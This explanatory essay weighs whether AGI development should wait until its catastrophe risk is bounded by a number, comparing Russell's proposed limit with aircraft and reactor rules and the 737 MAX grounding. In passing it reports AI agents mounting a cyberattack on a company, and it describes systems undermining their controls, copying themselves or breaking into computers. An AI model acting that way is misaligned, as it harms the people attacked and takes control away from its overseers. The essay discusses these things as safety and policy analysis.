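# Should AGI development be halted until its risk is bounded by a number, as for aircraft and nuclear reactors?

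## What a numerical limit on AI risk would mean

Under a numerical limit on AI risk, a developer could not build or release an AI system without first showing that the chance of a catastrophe was below an agreed figure. The idea comes from safety engineering, where regulators set such limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Some AI researchers want the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit of one in 100 million per year.

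AGI matters here partly because it might lead to superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, which then do the same. Whether people would be safe alongside such systems depends largely on alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its designers or humanity intend. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets out research priorities agreed at an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from universities, AI companies and governments. It acknowledges that scientists largely cannot say what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so alignment research mostly tests the narrower question of whether a system behaves as intended.

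Supporters of a limit worry most about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Singapore participants include both systems that actively undermine the controls on them and people passively ceding control. Passive ceding is hard to put a probability on, because a probability needs an event that either has or has not happened by some date, and people may cede control gradually without any such event.

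### Estimate, bound and threshold

A risk estimate is a best guess at the probability of a harm, and it may be too low. Suppose a warden decides each morning whether to open the gate to a town's skating pond. She looks at the ice, remembers other winters, and estimates a 1 in 50,000 chance per crossing that the ice breaks under a skater.

A risk bound is a number that the probability of harm has been shown not to exceed, under stated assumptions. Suppose a warden wants to bound the chance that the ice breaks during a crossing, and 3,000 people have crossed safely this winter. If the true chance of a break were one in 1,000 per crossing, there would be only about a 5% chance of 3,000 safe crossings in a row, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. So she can claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance is no higher than one in 1,000. (As a rule of thumb, $n$ crossings without a break give a bound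 of about $3/n$.) The claim assumes that every crossing carried the same chance, independently of the others, and that tomorrow's ice will be like the ice those people crossed, so it no longer holds after a thaw.

A risk threshold is the level of risk that a regulator or society declares acceptable. For example, a town council might set a threshold of one in 10,000 per crossing for people skating across ice. The council can't get that figure by measuring the ice, because it has to weigh the benefits of skating against the risk of drowning.

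The gate opens if the council compares its threshold with the warden's estimate, which is five times lower, but stays shut if it uses her upper bound, which is ten times higher. Nobody has shown that the ice is dangerous, but the warden can't yet show that it is safe. To do so by counting, she would need about 30,000 crossings in a row without the ice breaking, and people would have to make them before the ice had been shown to be safe. The dispute over AGI is similar. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on *estimated* risk. People who want AGI halted until developers have shown that it is safe are asking for a stricter test, in which the upper bound on the risk must be below the threshold.

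### Per what?

Each of these figures is meaningful only with a unit of exposure. A council might approve a risk of one in 10,000 per crossing because it seems tiny, but over a winter of 3,000 crossings, that is about a 26% chance of at least one break.

Regulators therefore write the unit into the rule. Koessler and her co-authors cite a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an American airliner from flying on and landing safely. They also report that British nuclear regulators consider the risk of a member of the public dying unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. The first rule counts aircraft failures per hour and the second counts deaths per year, so the 100,000-fold difference between the figures doesn't show how much safer aircraft are. Russell's figure uses a third unit, a year of exposure for all humanity at once.

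Some risks have no natural rate because the event happens only once. Suppose skaters have crossed a frozen lake 3,000 times, one at a time, and the whole town then walks out onto the ice together for a photograph. We can learn little from those crossings about whether the ice will hold, because no single skater put that much weight on it. Switching on the first AGI might be a one-time risk of this kind, while running thousands of copies of it for ten years would be more like a winter of single crossings. A numerical limit has to specify which of these it covers.

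A risk figure also depends on its baseline. Many AI developers report marginal risk, meaning how much a new system changes the risk relative to a baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this baseline varies among human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can keep approving releases because each adds little risk, even as the total risk becomes too high.

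### Records and degrees of belief

The 3,000 crossings are a record of past events, so anyone who distrusts the warden's bound can recount them. If the pond had never frozen before, she could still reasonably name a probability, but "one in 50,000" would then express how strongly she believed the ice would hold. A second warden looking at the same ice might say one in 50, and there would be no record of crossings to settle the disagreement. An engineer could partly help by calculating when the ice should break from its thickness, its strength and a skater's weight, but the answer would be reliable only to the extent that the engineer had considered all the ways ice can fail.

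Ziosi and colleagues find no relevant historical data on loss of control. Without such data, analysts may have to ask experts, but the same researchers say the proper use and limits of this method for AI are underexplored. They also warn that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Experts disagree about the chance of losing control within several years. The Singapore participants quote an earlier international review in which some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Averaging these views would summarize expert opinion but would not establish a bound on the risk.

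### The argument in premises

The case for a halt can be set out in four steps.

1. Governments require dangerous industries to show that their risk is low before they operate.
2. AGI could do more harm than an accident in any of those industries.
3. No developer can show a comparably low figure for AGI.
4. When the possible harm is that great, a developer who cannot show that the risk is low should wait.

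If all four claims hold, development, or at least release, should wait. The first three are factual, although the second concerns a future that nobody can inspect. The fourth is a value judgement. The first describes what societies have required of reactors, and whether to treat AGI the same way is a separate choice. That choice is easy to leave unstated because the first claim seems to imply it.

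The first premise is broadly right, but a little weaker than it sounds. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. It finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, taking the technology's advantages into account, and that developers must then demonstrate that their products are suitably safe. Developers usually do this by testing for predefined conditions, but passing those tests does not by itself establish the probability of harm. The argument therefore depends in large part on how far the aircraft and nuclear industries actually demonstrate that probability.

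The second premise is only a claim about what could happen, so disagreement among experts does not refute it. The difficulty is that safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), points out that the severity of existential catastrophe appears infinite, even if the chance of it is negligible. If the two are multiplied, no system passes at any probability above zero. The paper instead suggests the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle alone would not satisfy anyone who wants a halt, since the lowest practicable risk can still be very high. British nuclear regulators also set a figure above which a risk is unacceptable, however much effort has gone into reducing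 it. Russell proposes a limit on the probability of one named event, which avoids the multiplication.

The third premise has the firmest support. The *Singapore Consensus* says that quantitative risk bounds could one day give assurances like those that existing standards give for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. The 2026 edition, which followed a second conference, repeats both points. It also explains that more testing does not close the gap, because the worst behaviour that testers find is a *lower* bound on the worst that the system can do. Assurance of safety requires an upper bound. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as individuals, in the meetings that produced these documents, so the admission does not come only from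 the industry's critics.

Developers mostly have capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards or a pause. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. Most chose capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the results as largely qualitative or capability-based. Its example is "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, a phrase no outsider could enforce consistently. A capability threshold is like a rule that closes a frozen pond to skaters whenever the air temperature rises above freezing. The rule may be sensible, but it doesn't give the probability that the ice will break, and it is only as reliable as air temperature is at predicting whether the ice will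 hold.

The real disagreement is probably over the fourth premise. Koessler and her colleagues accept almost everything in the third. They call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they worry that a threshold would tempt companies to produce artificially low ones. Yet they conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and continue to make decisions mainly by capability. Supporters of a halt agree that the estimates are unreliable but conclude that companies should stop. Better measurement could make this disagreement less pressing, but it can't settle whether, when evidence is missing, developers should have to wait or the public should be exposed to a risk that nobody has bounded.

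Choosing the threshold is also a value judgement. According to Koessler and colleagues, it depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the figure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for the statistical certification of AI systems, likewise assigns the choice to public deliberation rather than to engineers or companies that certify themselves. It also cautions that for some jobs AI is taking over, such as emergency response, society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate and has no accident record from which to derive one.

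### Where a halt could bite

"Development or release should wait" covers rules of very different severity, depending on when in a system's life they apply.

The mildest rule would restrict only public release. A company could train, study and use the system, but could not offer it to customers until the risk figure had been established. Aircraft certification works roughly like this, since test crews fly prototypes before any airline carries passengers in that model. A release rule guards against misuse by outsiders but does much less about loss of control, because a system able to evade its overseers could do so from the company's own computers.

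A rule on use inside the company would address that. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use than about releases. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack internal procedures for making these decisions. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside the company, possibly over several generations of systems before the public saw one. Even under this rule, somebody could steal a system once it was trained.

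A rule on training would prevent the system from existing, which closes all of these routes. It also poses by far the hardest problem of evidence, because the developer would have to bound the risk of something that nobody has been able to test. The developer does know roughly how much computation it plans to use. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but Koessler and her co-authors consider computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable only as a first filter. With present methods, requiring a bound before training is therefore close to a ban, while requiring one before release leaves the developer some room to collect evidence. Someone could consistently accept all four premises for release but reject the fourth for training.

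## Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year

Russell's early statements on regulation contain no number. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that governments regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches by requiring the provider to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. If a provider can't do that, he wrote, "so be it". But he conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that pose an existential risk.

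So he began with a narrower requirement. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, he called "safe" too vague and asked developers to prove, at a minimum, that their systems would not cross "red lines" by doing obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He noted that a system that respected these red lines could still cause harm, but any system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately.

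In a talk the following July, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he wanted developers to make "high confidence statements" about their systems. He argued that the field resembled "avant-garde cookery theater" and should model itself on aviation and nuclear power. Engineers can analyse a whole reactor or aircraft because they built it from parts they understand. Developers of large AI models instead adjust billions of parameters in a vast number of small steps until the system performs well, and then cannot explain how it works.

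Russell was one of seven experts who graded AI companies on safety for the *AI Safety Index* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. He complained that none of the companies' safety work provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". A year later, he asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", as quoted by Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. He repeated the figure in a *Guardian* article of September 2026, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* ("Don't slow down, certify", 2026).

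The limit applies to loss of control in those two statements and to human extinction in others. People could lose control of AI and survive, so one in 100 million is a stricter limit when it applies to loss of control. Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft and hard to define for AI. He had told the Senate much the same. A regulator who adopted his limit would still have to define the event it applies to.

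### How he gets the number

In a newspaper interview in December 2025, Russell reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He compared this limit with the probabilities of catastrophe that company heads have given. Whitworth lists 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. These are personal guesses, and Russell complains that the companies can neither justify nor improve them.

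Russell doesn't explain why extinction should have to be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, rather than a million times rarer. He isn't scaling the limit by the number of deaths, since extinction would kill about eight million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000. He seems to take the strictest limit that people already accept for a dangerous machine and tighten it by a round factor because the harm is obviously worse. That is a reasonable way to start negotiating a limit, but it would support one in 10 billion about as well as one in 100 million.

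The comparison with the company heads also mixes units. Russell's limit is per year, and a figure like Amodei's 25% covers either an unstated period or the whole future. To compare them, we have to spread the total over some number of years. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, did give a period. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) reports that he put the chance of extinction at more than one in ten within a decade. If the annual risk $p$ is constant over the decade, then

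$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.0105.$$

That is about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit. Spreading the same 10% over a century gives about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times the limit.

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which matches this range exactly. He may have done the conversion, although he doesn't say so. Dividing 10% and 25% directly by his two limits would have given between 10 million and 250 million. Two months later, at a meeting in New Delhi, he appears to have divided directly. The Indian newspaper Mint (2026) quotes him saying that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", after he had mentioned company estimates of 10–20% and engineers who privately say 60 or 70%. Dividing risks of 10–50% by one in 100 million gives that factor. The reactor limit he had just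 cited, one in 10 million, would have given a factor ten times smaller.

These slips barely affect his conclusion, because the gap between the estimated risk and his limit is so large. Someone who thinks the company heads are far too gloomy might put the chance of extinction from AI at one in 1,000 over the coming century. That is about one in 100,000 a year, still 1,000 times Russell's limit. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel in Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". Many researchers would agree with her, but hardly any would claim to know that the risk is below one in 100 million a year. If developers had to prove that it was, this uncertainty would be enough to keep a system off the market.

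### The reactor figure moves

The figure for reactors varies by a factor of 100 in this debate. Russell used one in 10 million per year with Whitworth, and in Delhi he gave the same number as the requirement for European nuclear plants. In his comment for the 2025 index, the figure "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" is one in 100 million. Other versions of the comparison start from one in a million. (What reactor rules require is more complicated than any of these, partly because they distinguish between damage to the fuel and a release of radiation.)

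Applying Russell's own step, a limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for meltdowns, to each starting point gives quite different rules for AI:

| Tolerated meltdown risk per year | Resulting limit on extinction per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 billion |

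The limit could therefore lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000. This uncertainty doesn't affect the number's use in polemics, since an annual risk of 1% or even 0.1% exceeds the limit in every row. But it would matter a great deal to a developer trying to comply, because each tenfold reduction in the limit would require more evidence, and ten times as much if the evidence came only from trouble-free operation.

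The version in the 2025 index also makes no allowance for extinction being worse than a meltdown. If reactors had to meet one in 100 million, the same limit for AI would let humanity lose control of its machines as often as a reactor may melt down. Russell's position is more coherent as he explained it to Whitworth, with one in 10 million as the reactor figure and one in 100 million as the stricter limit that follows from it.

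### Is one in 100 million strict?

One way to judge the limit is by the average number of deaths that it allows. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so an annual extinction risk of $10^{-8}$ gives an expected toll of

$$10^{-8} \times 8.2 \times 10^{9} = 82 \text{ deaths a year.}$$

Almost certainly, no one would die in a given year, but otherwise everyone would. Still, an average of 82 deaths a year is tiny for a technology used across the world. Each person's risk would be one in 100 million a year, 10,000 times lower than the level British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public.

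Someone who cares only about expected deaths might therefore find the limit absurdly strict. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delaying even one modest cure could cause far more than 82 deaths a year. But the same arithmetic also counts against accepting the risks that company staff have named. At 1% a year, the expected toll is about 82 million deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. Even an AI that prevented every other death would not offset that toll while the risk lasted. This count also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

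Regulators of industrial hazards consider more than expected deaths, because one accident that kills many people causes a different kind of public concern from many small accidents that kill the same number in total. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, proposed that a single industrial activity poses an intolerable risk if it is likely to kill 50 or more people in one accident more often than once in 5,000 years.

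We can extend this to extinction by assuming that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The product of frequency and deaths then stays constant. For the HSE's criterion it is

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times 50 = 0.01 \text{ deaths a year,}$$

and for an event that kills everyone, the highest tolerable frequency is

$$\frac{0.01}{8.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-12} \text{ a year,}$$

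or about one in 800 billion. Russell's limit is some 8,000 times more lenient. The number that looked absurdly strict as a matter of expected deaths now looks lax.

I would not want a regulator to adopt the second figure, and the HSE never proposed it.

The criterion sets a limit for a single death toll and was meant for accidents at places like chemical works. The extension applies it to a toll more than 160 million times larger, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If an accident ten times as deadly had to be 100 times rarer, which is a defensible rule for people who especially dread large disasters, the limit would be near $7 \times 10^{-21}$ a year, and no evidence could ever show that a risk was that low.

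The HSE's criterion also applies to one activity among many in a country, while a limit on extinction would have to cover all the world's AI developers together. And it assumes that other people survive to care for the injured, compensate the families and change the rules. Extinction would leave nobody to do this, so treating it as 8.2 billion ordinary deaths probably understates how bad it is, and accident criteria provide no way to calculate by how much. The exercise shows only that applying existing rules for large accidents consistently does not produce a limit of one in 100 million. Russell's limit has to be defended separately, as a choice about what risk humanity should accept.

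### "Too difficult for us to comply"

In his 2024 talk, Russell said the companies' main objection is that they could not comply with any rule requiring a high-confidence statement about the safety of their systems. He said they add that China would take over the world if governments insisted on one. This is an opponent's paraphrase of the narrative behind their lobbying, but Russell's own view is close to their technical claim. In the 2024 index he said that it did not seem possible to give quantitative guarantees for giant black boxes trained on vast quantities of data, and that the current direction might be "a dead end".

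He replies that this is the companies' problem, not the human race's, because the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements. He illustrates this with an alternative history of aviation in which breeders of ever larger birds win out over the Wright brothers. When the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a bird to carry passengers, the agency points out that in all the tests the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress to get rid of the regulations.

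This seems right as an argument about the burden of proof, because a standard has no force if the regulator lowers it whenever a product can't meet it. But the story is funny partly because we know that aeroplanes work and that the bird breeders could have built them instead. Russell's alternatives to today's AI are much less mature. They include systems that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, and "formal oracles" that may only choose the next valid step in a proof. In the same talk, he admitted that he was not ready to tell anyone to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these. For now, his reply amounts to telling the companies to wait, possibly for a long time, until somebody develops a workable alternative. He would accept that, and he suggests that formal oracles could provide a good deal of economic value in the meantime.

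Russell told Whitworth that the China half of the objection wrongly assumes that China is unregulated, when developers there have to submit their systems to rigorous government testing. This is a fair answer to the claim that any American rule would handicap only American developers. It is a weaker answer for this rule, because passing tests falls far short of proving a risk below one in 100 million, and Russell doesn't claim that China requires such proof.

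Russell also does not expect companies to hold themselves to the limit. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he imagines a chief executive who announces that the next system will stay in the laboratory until the company has solved the control problem. The investors would fire the executive, and "no good would come of it". He therefore addresses his demand to governments, which could impose the same condition on every company they regulate.

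### A barrier instead of a speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. InternetUA reports that he compared the idea to Formula One's safety car, which slows all the drivers in dangerous conditions without stopping the race.

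Russell thinks this is the wrong comparison. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026), he likens it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier across the track that a company may pass only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties. In his *Guardian* article, he makes the point with aircraft, arguing that certification should take as long as necessary, even if that is more than a year, and that nobody would want Boeing to release a new model every year in the hope that there had been enough time to finish the tests.

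Russell and Amodei agree more than these images suggest. Russell told NDTV that Amodei's essay was right to call for a rule that models reaching a certain level of capability need certificates showing that they meet defined safety criteria. They still disagree about what happens when the time runs out. A two-year slowdown ends whether or not anyone has learned how to control the systems, while a barrier stays in place until somebody meets the condition. Russell says that if nobody can, humanity is entitled to stop for good, despite the trillions of dollars already invested.

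How much a barrier protects people then depends on the condition for passing it. If a company could satisfy it with a set of passed tests and a well-written report, the barrier might delay a release by a few months, less than Amodei's slowdown would. A limit of one in 100 million per year would, with present methods, stop every system it applied to, making the certification scheme close to a ban.

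Russell is less definite about when the limit should apply. His comparisons with aircraft and medicines concern release, and so do his Senate statements. But Whitworth reports that Russell also signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on *developing* superintelligence until it could be done safely. The choice matters because AI systems can do harm before release. The Hindustan Times article describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents mounted a cyberattack on an AI startup, Hugging Face, and how Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model. Breaking into other computers is one of the red lines that Russell proposed in 2023. A limit that took effect only at release would not have prevented either attack.

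## Aircraft: one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aircraft certification is a working model for Russell's barrier, and its best-known figure is one in a billion per flight hour. In the United States, that figure is associated with section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the systems of large airliners but does not contain the number. The section's current text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that each catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause it. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all control over the tail, whatever causes it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that the condition is not expected to occur in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that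 type.

The number comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that the FAA published alongside the rule. It interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less. It allows $10^{-7}$ for "hazardous" conditions, which might kill a few people, and $10^{-5}$ for "major" ones, which might injure some. A result up to three times the strictest limit can still pass, because manufacturers rarely know component failure rates precisely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has almost the same rule, and the 2024 revision removed most of the remaining differences.

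### Where the billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with their work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's history of the method, they began with the accident record, which suggested about one severe accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems, and the rest to everything else. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together could have a probability of at most

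$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

To check a design against that total, an engineer would have had to analyse every system on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

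Nobody had counted the 100 conditions. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide to the same rule, admits that regulators assumed the number "arbitrarily".

The first figure in the derivation, one fatal accident per million hours, is roughly one accident in a 100-year life spent entirely in the air. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which promotes aviation safety, points out that a life of that length lasts about 876,000 hours.

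The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to a single failure condition, and the total for all systems is 100 times higher. Suppose 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, or 300 million hours in all. A condition exactly at the limit would have about a 26% chance of occurring at least once. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, we should expect 30 catastrophes. The FAA warns that its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

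Regulators had decades of crashes to count before they chose a limit, and they set it by requiring new aircraft to be at least as safe as the old ones. AGI has no such record on which to base a limit. Özcan notes that several dangerous industries adopted risk thresholds surprisingly late, often after an accident that harmed the public.

### Counting the ways to fail

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list what each system does, imagine the system failing or doing the wrong thing, and classify the effect from harmless to catastrophic. This step involves no probabilities. The FAA calls it "necessarily qualitative" and says a complete list requires experienced engineering judgement. The assessment determines how much analysis the engineers must do next and which limit they must meet.

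For a catastrophic condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree. Suppose two hydraulic channels move a control surface and the aircraft is lost if both fail. The engineers write "surface stops responding" at the top and join the two channels below it with an AND gate, because both have to fail. Below each channel they put an OR gate leading to a broken pump, a stuck valve or a lost power supply, any one of which would disable that channel. They then work upwards from the failure rates of the parts, roughly adding probabilities at an OR gate and multiplying them at an AND gate.

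If each channel fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10},$$

ten times better than the limit. But the two channels may share a weakness, such as a batch of contaminated fluid. If just 1% of failures disable both at once, those shared failures alone contribute

$$0.01 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7},$$

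which is 100 times worse than the limit. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help. With independent failures it would lower the figure to $10^{-15}$, but the shared failures would keep it at $10^{-7}$. To meet the limit, the engineers would have to show that fewer than about one failure in 10,000 affects both channels, which is much harder than measuring how often a pump breaks.

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. In 1989, the fan disk of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Multiplying the failure rates of the three systems would have given a tiny probability of losing them all, but that calculation would have left out the possibility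 of a single event disabling them together.

The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure. Engineers inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They also trace the effects of outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire, and look for design and maintenance errors that could affect every channel. If they can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. This rule is older than the current guidance. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA asked designers to assume that any component could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability".

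The FAA does not rely only on multiplying probabilities, even for independent failures, because a backup that has failed unnoticed leaves the aircraft one fault away from disaster. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 0.4% chance of being present and a second fault has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million per flight. The product is one in a billion per 2.5-hour flight, which is within the limit. The design still does not comply, because the FAA allows at most a 0.1% chance that such a hidden fault is present.

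The inputs can also be far off. For flights that stall, meaning the wings lose lift, the FAA lists an older figure of one in 100,000 and a newer one, from a Dutch research centre, of one in 20 million. An engineer's choice between them would change the result 200-fold.

The agency exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their chances. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It exempts jammed flight controls for a similar reason. For complex software, too, manufacturers rely mainly on a disciplined development process rather than on calculated probabilities. Opponents of a numerical limit on AI could fairly cite the exemptions, since regulators let airliners fly without calculating the probability of a failed evacuation. But regulators had long experience of evacuations on which to base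 the design rules.

The calculation also leaves out the probability that the crew makes a mistake, which the FAA considers infeasible to calculate. If a warning is recognizable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will always respond correctly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on such a safeguard in the 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, where they produced extra lift that tended to raise the nose when it was already high. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

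MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two vanes that measured its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

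Boeing's engineers classified the effect of MCAS wrongly pushing the nose down in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. They assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds, pull back on the control column, correct the stabilizer with a switch and, if necessary, cut the power to its motor, as they had learned to do for other stabilizer faults. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, without simulating the broken vane that would cause the movement. A broken vane would also set off other alarms, shake the control column and make the airspeed readings disagree. A congressional investigation found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

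Boeing's classification of the failure mattered more than any calculation of its probability. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out a design that depended on one vane, however rarely vanes break. By rating it as major, Boeing avoided both that ban and the limit of one failure per billion flight hours. Outside reviewers had little chance to catch the mistake. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

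On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day. They survived by cutting power to the stabilizer motor, with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

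The FAA responded by reminding pilots of that procedure. Its analysts also estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, an estimate that a congressional committee made public a year later. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A vane had again given a false reading. This crew did cut the power to the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

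The two crashes killed 346 people within 22 months of the type's first passenger flight. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by then. Even if all of them had flown ten hours a day throughout, which overstates their use, they would have logged only about 2.6 million hours. That is one MCAS crash per 1.3 million hours, a rate nearly 800 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

### A halt that worked

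China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, Europe a day later, and the United States on 13 March. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and Europe followed in January 2021.

The FAA's conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service dealt with each part of the failure. Boeing had to make MCAS compare readings from both vanes and stay off if they disagreed. MCAS could act only once each time the nose rose too high, and pilots had to be able to overcome it with the control column. Boeing also had to separate wires that a single fault could have damaged together, although this common-cause problem had played no part in either crash. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and airlines had to test the sensors and fly each aircraft empty before it carried passengers again. In the four years after the FAA lifted its order, nobody died in a crash of a 737 MAX.

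The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is good evidence that governments can stop a valuable product worldwide within days, keep it stopped for well over a year and let it return in a safer form. It cost Boeing some $20 billion. But the grounding was not prompted by a risk figure exceeding a limit. The FAA had an alarming risk estimate after the first crash, yet it acted only after a second crash killed another 157 people. Before the aircraft could return, regulators required repairs to a fault that investigators had already diagnosed, but not proof of a new failure probability for the whole aircraft.

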